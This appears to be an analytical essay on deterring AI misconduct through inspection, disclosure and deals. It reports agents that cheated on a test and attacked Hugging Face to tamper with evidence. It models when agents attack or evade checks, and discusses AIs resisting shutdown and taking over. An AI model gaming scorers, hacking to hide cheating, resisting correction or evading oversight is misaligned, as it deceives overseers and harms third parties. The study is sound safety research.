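
A warning is easy to dismiss when it comes from the party responsible. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's disclosure of its model's hacking was mainly public relations. Some customers will pay for a model that is good at hacking, so admitting to an attack can look like advertising. Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

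Independent investigators can make a warning more believable, but in this case they depended on the company they were investigating. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed the questions and dates with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They say that no important information is missing unless the report notes it. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and argued that the law should compel access after serious incidents, with the independence that American transport accident investigators have.

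Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, a problem that compulsion might not remove. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Suppose a company would lose 100 by disclosing an incident and 300 if someone else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the company expects to lose 60 by hiding the incident, so it hides it. It would have reason to warn others if it lost less than 60 by disclosing, or if the chance of exposure rose above one in three.

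A warning is also more useful if it comes quickly. Within days of the disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure for more information, but the full accounts appeared five weeks later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a compromise in which a narrow first investigation quickly gives other parties the basic facts and a deeper one follows.

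Frequent warnings can also become routine. Suppose an overseer loses 10 by responding to a warning and 100 by ignoring a serious one. If 5 warnings in 100 are serious, the average loss from ignoring one is 5, so it is sensible to ignore them all. If the people who issue warnings can pick out the 10 most worrying, and these include the 5 serious ones, the average loss from ignoring one of the 10 is 50, so the overseer should respond. False warnings do more lasting harm. Roberts recounts that the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies concluded that they could not rely on American evidence, which later made it harder to build coalitions against states that really were violating treaties.

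### What a disclosure teaches the next violator

Violators can also read warnings. The July agents had read the published paper on their test, which explains that a scorer should check how an agent got its answer as well as whether the answer is right. They had already found the right answers by cheating and thought this check would fail them. Graber (2026) argues in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* that this belief, more than the difficulty of the tasks, led them to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had not built the check into its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

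Graber models the attack as a mean field game, in which each of many similar players responds to the population as a whole. An agent has cheated and believes with probability π that the scorer will check. If it does nothing, it passes with probability 1 − π. If it attacks, it may succeed in altering the evidence and pass for certain, a gain of π. Or someone may stop it first, so that it scores zero, a loss of 1 − π. Let ψ be the rate at which an attacker succeeds and η the rate at which it expects someone to stop it. Leaving aside any wish to help the group, attacking does not pay as long as ψπ ≤ η(1 − π), or

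η/(η + ψ) ≥ π.

The left side is the chance that someone stops the attacker before it succeeds, so this is the deterrence condition again, with π as the threshold.

The agents shared six discoveries that made attacking easier. In one version of the model, each discovery doubles the attackers' rate of success. At the start, an agent would attack only if it was more than 91 percent sure of the check, but after the sixth discovery it would attack if it was more than 13.5 percent sure. This version matches five of the six features of the record that Graber tested, although he took the times of the discoveries from the record. Its agents don't influence each other, except that they all learn of the same discoveries. A human disclosure that included working methods could lower the threshold for attacking in the same way for any later system that read it.

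Graber also cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which research agents evaded the next review more often if they learned that a reviewer had caught them. Inspectors who explain how they caught a violator may therefore make the next one harder to catch.

Yet other overseers need details to protect themselves. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Inspectors can reduce the conflict by telling everyone what the violator did but explaining how it worked only to the people who can fix the weakness. OpenAI has since reported vulnerabilities directly to the companies whose software contained them. This works less well when thousands of organisations run the same software, because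 somebody has to decide which of them to trust.

### When violators go unpunished

Other systems may also learn from a warning that nothing happens to violators. In one of Graber's simulations, attackers succeed at a rate of 1 and every agent is 40 percent sure that the scorer will check. All of the agents attack if they expect someone to stop them at a rate of 0.25 or 0.5, and none attack if they expect a rate of 1 or more. The expectation is enough to deter them even if nobody is watching, and nobody was watching during the real attack.

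Graber's agents never revise that expectation, but he notes that real ones would after watching others attack for days without consequences. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that nobody is watching and that a monitor stops each attacker with a 5 percent chance every hour. After ten attackers have each worked for ten hours without interruption, the agent should put the chance of a monitor at 0.6 percent. Graber concludes that the fear of detection wears off unless detection is sometimes real and visible. This is a suggested extension of the model, and it can't be tested against the July record because nobody knows how much danger the agents saw.

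Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models this kind of learning by a firm facing an inspector. The inspector is either constrained and rarely able to audit, or able to audit more often by trying harder. The firm can't tell which kind it faces, but it sees whether an audit takes place. Each period without an audit leads the firm to think it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

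Suppose a constrained inspector completes an audit 10 percent of the time, and an unconstrained inspector working at full effort completes one 50 percent of the time. An audit finds a violation 80 percent of the time. The firm initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the inspector is constrained.

| Missed audits in a row | Belief that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of detecting a violation |
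|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 34% |
| 1 | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 21% |
| 5 | 83% | 14% |

If a firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 from a detected one, the deterrence threshold is a 25 percent chance of detection. A firm that looks only at the current period therefore starts violating after three missed audits, even if the inspector has been trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Firms in his model also care about future profits, which they lose if the inspector catches them, so they may comply for much longer. But under his conditions, a long enough run of missed audits always leads to violation.

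An audit that finds nothing can still interrupt a run of missed audits. In the example, one such audit after three missed ones lowers the belief that the inspector is constrained from 59 to 23 percent, and the chance of detection rises to 33 percent. Inspectors with limited resources might therefore do better to complete some audits regularly and in public than to save all their effort for a few difficult ones.

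In Lukyanov's model, detection always ends the relationship, so the model does not cover detected violations that go unpunished. But observers could learn about a government's will to punish in the same way. Suppose a determined government punishes 80 percent of the violations it knows about, an indifferent one punishes 10 percent, and observers start with a 20 percent belief that the government is indifferent. They expect a 66 percent chance of punishment. That falls to 43 percent after one publicised violation with no punishment, and to 22 percent after two. In these examples, a single unpunished case lowers expectations much more than a missed audit does, because an audit can be missed for many innocent reasons.

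Publicising a violation can weaken deterrence if nobody responds to it. Keeping it secret avoids this only if other potential violators would not find out some other way, and it deprives everyone else of the warning. The response doesn't have to be a penalty. Potential violators who see humans stop attempts quickly will expect their own to fail too. Graber suggests planting decoy credentials that no legitimate task would use and that alert the defenders when an agent tries them. An agent that knew about the decoys would have to treat any credential it found as a possible trap.

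It is unclear how far the July attack went unpunished. The research model lost its chance to act when OpenAI locked away its weights, and a later system might count that as a penalty if it identified with the model. OpenAI paid for the pauses and the repairs. But Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, because an offence requires someone to break in knowingly. Other companies may conclude that they will face no legal penalty if their agents do the same.

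### After a decisive violation

A warning helps only someone who can still act on it. If an AI permanently takes over one company's computers, that company may be beyond help, but others that run the same model can shut their copies down. A country that loses its independence to a rival's AI can no longer benefit from learning how it happened, though its neighbours may. If the violation is decisive against all of humanity, nobody can act on the warning.

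Warnings about that kind of violation have to come from earlier violations that failed or did limited harm. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the outside investigators, calls the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a smaller violation comes before a decisive one, and an 80 percent chance that inspectors detect it and make it public. Suppose also that at least 6 of 10 parties must act to prevent the decisive violation. If each party independently has a 50 percent chance of acting on a warning, there is an 18 percent chance that the warning comes and enough parties act on it. If each has an 80 percent chance of acting, that rises to 46 percent. It can't exceed 48 percent even if every party always acts, because the other 52 percent of the time there is no warning.

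The chance that a smaller violation comes first depends on the AI. One that complies until it can win gives no such warning. The July agents were not like that. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, when the agents discussed altering their records, they always meant to deceive the automated scorer, never people. Agents that also set out to deceive people would probably have left investigators much less to publish.

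## Reasons to comply other than fear of punishment

An AI with nothing to fear will comply even when nobody is watching if complying (V) is worth at least as much to it as a successful violation (W). In that case, the conclusion of the argument against inspection, that such an AI will violate, is wrong.

### The ring of Gyges and Hume's weak creatures

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would do the same as an unjust one. On this view, justice is a compromise. People would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and they most fear being wronged without being able to retaliate, so they agree to do without both.

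Glaucon is putting a common opinion as strongly as he can. Socrates answers near the end of the book that justice is the best thing for the soul itself, so the soul ought to act justly with or without the ring. In the deterrence condition, the ring sets p to zero. Glaucon assumes that W exceeds V for everyone, and Socrates assumes that V exceeds W for anyone who understands their own good. But Socrates' conclusion is about what people ought to do, and someone who misjudged their own good would still use the ring to rob the market.

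Glaucon sees that watching people under ordinary conditions can't settle the disagreement. To find out whether a man is just for the sake of justice, Glaucon would take away every honour and reward that justice brings and let everyone think the man wicked. An inspectee that has complied only under inspection has never faced such a test.

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered a case in which wrongdoing could be detected but not punished. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, too weak in body and mind ever to resist or to make humans suffer for provoking them. Hume concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, and only human compassion and kindness would protect them. For Hume, rules of justice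 exist because they are useful to the parties that keep them, and here the stronger party would have no use for them. *Hume on Resentment* adds that the creatures could obey and could resent their position, but would neither take part in the conventions of justice nor benefit from them.

Humans facing a far more capable AI would be in the position of Hume's creatures, who are rational but too weak to resist. They might see every theft and be unable to do anything about it. Hume's examples suggest that kindness can be a weak protection. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the Indians had tempted them to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. He also thought that men in many nations had enough force to keep women in a similar subjection, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance. A weaker party may therefore do better if the stronger side is divided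 and its members want something from the weaker party.

### What compliance must be worth

Suppose a successful violation is worth W = 1,000, a stopped one is worth L = 0, and humans stop 90 percent of violations. A violation is then worth 100 on average, so complying must be worth at least 100. This minimum falls as humans stop more violations.

| Violations that humans stop | What compliance must be worth |
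|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

Better detection reduces how much humans must offer an AI to behave well. Without detection, they would have to offer as much as the AI could take by misbehaving.

The AI must also believe the offer. Suppose that complying is already worth 20 to it, so humans need to add 80 when they stop 90 percent of violations. If the AI thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that they will pay, the reward must be 160. At 5 percent, it must be 1,600, more than the whole prize. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* likewise argues that humans need to offer more generous terms to make up for the AI's doubts.

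### Deals with AI systems

In *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. The offer is meant for "early schemers", AIs that conspire against humans but have little chance of taking over. An AI with a 2 percent chance of seizing a prize of 1,000 should accept anything worth more than 20, whereas one with a 95 percent chance would want at least 950. The three concede that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want such a deal, but they hope weaker ones will help humans stop them.

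An accepted offer is also evidence that a model is a schemer. Suppose 10 percent of models are schemers, 60 percent of schemers accept the offer, and 5 percent of the other models falsely claim to be schemers to get the payment. About 57 percent of the models that accept are then schemers, which is enough to justify a closer look. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* at LessWrong worries that a confession might not convince sceptics, and would pay something for an admission of misalignment but more for compelling evidence of it. The commenter also thinks the case for deals is extremely strong if schemers may have bounded or diminishing wants, because such an AI takes little to satisfy.

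Humans have trouble making credible promises to an AI because it has no ordinary way to sue someone who breaks one. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a scheme suggested by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. The AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans pay it later if they can verify that it complied. The AI has to trust certain named people to keep their word and the courts to uphold those people's contracts, which courts already do, but it doesn't have to trust the party making the offer. Nardo thinks this might convince an AI more than a right to sue, because human courts might not side with an AI against humans when it mattered.

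Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a named person will honour the promise and a 95 percent chance that the courts will still be working. Its chance of getting paid is then 76 percent. If three such people act independently and the AI needs payment from only one of them, the chance rises to about 94 percent. Adding more people can't raise it above 95 percent, because all the contracts depend on the same courts. Nardo accepts that the legal system might not survive a concentration of power or human extinction.

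Deals of this kind still need inspection, and false alarms make them worth less to the AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* accepts that human credibility is a key bottleneck but considers it easier to solve than earlier work does. It recommends considering deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, which would not rely on humans keeping promises for years.

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that people who think it wrong to deceive an AI have a further reason to honour a promise to it, which could make the promise more credible. But developers have reasons to show AIs false situations, for instance to test how they behave. If 99 out of 100 offers that an AI receives are tests, it should give little weight to the real one. Humans could reserve one channel for real offers and never use it for tests, even when a test there would be very informative.

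### An AI that restrains itself

Some reasons for restraint don't depend on a promise from humans. Thompson also considers a zinc-seeking superintelligence too strong for humans to punish, and describes three situations in which it still holds back.

The most favourable has several equally strong AIs, each dominant in its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 20 this year but only 8 in each later year, because people have left. Taking a moderate share brings 15 every year. The AI gives up 5 now to gain 7 a year later on, and it prefers this if it values next year's income at no less than 42 percent of this year's. Thompson's general condition is

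δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where S is the gain from taking everything, T the yearly gain from taking a share, s the yearly gain after people leave, and δ the value today of one unit of next year's income.

The same condition applies to a single AI that people can't escape. If it takes everything, people have little reason to produce much next year, and its income falls. A patient AI therefore taxes them instead. Thompson takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure autocrat plunders less than a passing bandit. The AI might also commit itself to a fixed tax so that people produce more.

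In the worst case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so an AI that wants more must pay in advance. Suppose zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring humans and doing something else is worth 6 now. The AI will pay in advance if it values a unit on delivery at least 60 percent as much as a unit now.

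| Situation | What it requires | How humans fare |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs compete for people | People can move, some rival takes less, the AIs don't collude, and the local AI values later income | They lose part of their output every year |
| A patient monopolist taxes people | The AI values later income and gets more from taxing people than from taking over their resources | They lose part of their output every year and can't leave. If the AI is impatient, they lose everything |
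| Humans withhold output | The AI wants the output, can wait for it and can't force people to work | The AI pays them in advance, or ignores them and they live at subsistence |

Thompson ranks the last situation as the worst for humans, although a sale on credit in that game gives them the same payoff as ordinary trade. Humans do badly if the AI can't wait, and they would also do badly if it could threaten them until they produced more, which the game doesn't allow. Thompson treats an enslaved population as a case of the patient monopolist. He expects the AI to provide food, healthcare and education only to the extent that they raise output, so this kind of restraint guarantees humans little.

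Thompson concludes that full confiscation requires sanctions, exit and patience all to fail. But this conclusion also depends on the AI gaining more from taxing humans than from seizing their resources. Suppose the AI in the example could use the mines itself and earn 16 a year after taking everything. It would then gain more by taking everything, both this year and in every later year, so even a very patient AI would do it. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a party better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others. An AI with better uses for its computing power might leave the mining to humans.

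Patience is also a doubtful safeguard. Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire, since a powerful AI of this kind would have no reason to preserve what it could tax later. Thompson is right about an AI that can already take everything. But a weaker AI, the kind developers can still train, has less reason to spend years preparing a takeover if it cares only about the near future.

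An AI that wants nothing from humans might still harm them as a by-product, for example by polluting. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But having more reason to pay doesn't give humans anything that a self-sufficient AI would accept.

### Rights to contract and own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should create more of these gains from trade. They consider AIs that are at least partly misaligned, can plan strategically and have at least moderate power. Under present law, AI companies own their systems and have good reason to turn off an AI whose goals overlap with theirs by 40 percent if a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The AI has good reason to resist, and its resistance gives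 humans more reason to act first.

They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. These illustrative payoffs have that structure.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 50 each | Humans 0, AI 80 |
| Humans attack | Humans 80, AI 0 | 20 each |

Threatening the AI with legal sanctions adds little, because it already expects humans to turn it off. V is then close to L, so the deterrence threshold is close to 100 percent. A right not to be shut down would raise V, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. They also think such rights are roughly zero-sum.

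A contract in which humans and AIs agree not to destroy each other would fail too, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI might provide a cure for a disease in exchange for computing power. Courts can enforce a bargain of this size, and both sides gain from it. If the AI gives up 3 to provide a cure worth 10 to humans, and humans give up 4 to provide computing power worth 8 to the AI, humans gain 6 and the AI gains 5.

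Suppose peace lets each side gain 5 a year from trade, with a 95 percent chance each year that trade continues into the next. This raises the value of peace by 100, to 150. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace now does better by keeping it too. If it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 20 instead of 0. Trade thus makes peace possible, but each side will keep the peace only if it thinks there is at least a 22 percent chance that the other will.

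The proposal depends on trade remaining worth more than victory. If a successful surprise attack became worth 200 to the AI instead of 80, a peace worth 150 would no longer be enough to keep it from attacking. Property rights could bring this about by letting an AI accumulate the resources it would use in an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade may stay valuable longer than many expect, because humans could remain better at some tasks and might keep a comparative advantage even after that. They regard these rights as the basis for imposing legal duties on AIs later, and don't claim that the rights remove the danger.

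### When the AI no longer needs humans

Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* challenges this kind of hope with a model in which humans and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources that the AI has made more productive. A peaceful agreement doesn't guarantee that humans end up at least as well off as they were before the AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before.

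Suppose resources have become five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, humans then need a fifth of them to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them that much only if

dependence + imposable cost > share needed.

Dependence is the fraction of output the AI would lose without human cooperation. The imposable cost is the output humans could destroy if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.

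| Dependence | Imposable cost | Total | Can humans keep the 20 percent they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | Yes |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | Yes |
| 10% | 2% | 12% | No |
| 0% | 15% | 15% | No |

If the share needed to keep people working is also below the total, a "yes" means only that an acceptable agreement exists. Suppose 5 percent of resources is enough to keep people working, and a conflict would cost humans 80 percent of their earlier welfare. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer the 5 percent. Humans would accept, because that share gives them about 35 percent of their earlier welfare, compared with 20 percent after a conflict.

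Mohseni assumes that both terms on the left of the inequality shrink as capability grows. An AI that can do all human work, with robots that can build and maintain its computers, doesn't depend on people. If humans can destroy 20 units of output, an AI producing 100 units could lose a fifth of its output, but one producing 1,000 could lose only 2 percent. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, dependence might not disappear, and Mohseni says trade could then continue to protect people.

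In the model, Thompson's rivalry between AIs can raise the human share only as far as the value of human cooperation, which falls to zero if no AI needs humans. Comparative advantage likewise implies only that humans add something to production, which may be less than the share they need. Groups of people who can replace each other also lower their own price by competing. Mohseni points to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles.

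His answer to Salib and Goldstein follows from this. Rights to contract and own property keep the peace only while continued trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Once humans can offer it little and do it little harm, someone else has to enforce those rights. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on that AI's attitude to humans. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that need nothing from humans and run no risk by attacking them, so they and he disagree mostly about how soon such AIs might appear.

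### How much the AI must care

Mohseni concludes that after humans lose their leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI is aligned with them. He measures alignment by the weight α that the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal. If the AI is fully independent and has capability κ, and resources are again five times as productive in human hands, α must reach the following levels for humans to stay as well off.

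| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargaining | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 35% |
| 10 | 76% | 84% |
| 100 | 97% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.8% |

For an AI to leave humans the share x that they need, it must give their welfare a weight of at least κx/(κx + b), where κ is the AI's capability and b is human welfare before AI. By leaving them that share, the AI gives up κx of its own goal and secures b of human welfare. A more capable AI gives up more for the same human benefit, so it has to care more about humans. Mohseni notes that the individual percentages depend on the units, and claims only that the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows.

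Even that claim assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with what humans would get from them. α can stay well below 1 if the AI's goal is satiable, or if humans' productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. With human productivity always at five times κ, the requirement stays at 35 percent in every row of the last column. Mohseni doubts that human productivity would keep pace in this way, because people always need some land, food and energy, and an open-ended goal can use any amount.

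Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI that wants nothing humans have could leave them with everything they had before. He also agrees that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people who care only about consumption, because satisfying them takes few resources. But an AI with insatiable goals would compete with people for land and energy even without attacking them.

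Even an AI with a bounded goal can conflict with people who want to be able to correct it, because correction threatens that goal. The more often people would correct the AI, the more it must care about them to accept their control. Suppose the goal is worth 0.8 to the AI and people give control a weight of 0.4. If full human control means a 50 percent chance of correction, the required level of care, α, is 50 percent. If correction is certain, it rises to 67 percent.

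### Promises made before the balance shifts

Until the AI becomes independent, humans can still refuse to let it become more capable. Suppose stopping now leaves humans and the AI with 50 each. Continuing would produce 500 in total, but by then the AI would be strong enough to leave humans only 20, so humans stop and both sides miss a possible gain. If the AI could bind itself now to leave humans 100 later, humans would continue and the AI would get 400. Mohseni recommends building such commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition, because the AI will set the terms of any later commitment.

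Here the AI's promise has to be credible, whereas Redwood Research and Nardo were concerned with human promises. Mohseni acknowledges that an AI that becomes much more capable may find a way around a device built by its weaker predecessors. He adds that an AI that cared enough about humans would not need the device, while moderate care might not be enough.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives another reason to agree early. Some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Suppose two parties each have a 50 percent chance of ending up with all 100 units, and each values x units at x/(x + 10). Without a deal, each has an expected value of 0.45. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20 units, each has an expected value of 0.78. Once the outcome is known, the winner has no reason to agree. An early agreement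 can also lock in terms that the parties would reject after learning more, which is why many people want to delay lasting agreements.

A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it also enables extortion and brinkmanship. An AI that can bind itself to leave humans 100 can also bind itself to destroy something unless they accept 20.

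### Alignment and the deterrence condition

Caring about humans can supplement inspection without replacing it. Suppose an AI scores 1,000 on its own goal if a violation succeeds, 100 if it complies and 0 if humans catch it violating. Human welfare is 0 if the violation succeeds and 1,000 otherwise. If the AI weighs its own goal and human welfare as in Mohseni's model, the deterrence threshold depends on α as follows.

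| Weight on human welfare (α) | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 45% | 45% |
| 50% | No inspection needed |

As the AI's alignment strengthens, the detection rate needed to deter it hardly changes at first and then drops quickly. Partial alignment therefore helps inspectors little until it is nearly strong enough to make them unnecessary. Inspectors who can detect only half of all violations would be relying almost entirely on the AI's care to prevent them.

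Developers may also make an AI care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as a measured score. In Mohseni's model, if half the weight an AI appears to give human welfare goes to a part of the score unrelated to welfare, an α of 50 percent has the same effect as one of 33 percent. Deterring the AI in the example would then require an 80 percent chance of detection, although none had seemed necessary.

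Alignment can give an AI a reason to want inspection. Mohseni reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine that pursues human preferences but is unsure what they are will defer to human control. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of helping humans by 10 and a 40 percent chance of harming them by 30. Going ahead without a check is worth −6 on average. If humans check the plan first and judge it correctly 80 percent of the time, submitting it is worth 2.4 on average, so an AI that wants what humans want submits it.

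This reason weakens as the AI becomes surer of its own judgment. If it is 95 percent confident that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 8 and submitting the plan is worth 7.3, because humans might wrongly reject it. The AI would then do better, by its own estimate, to evade the check, even though it has exactly the same aims as the humans. Humans also do better on average if the AI's confidence is justified, but if it is overconfident, they lose the check that would have caught most of its bad plans.
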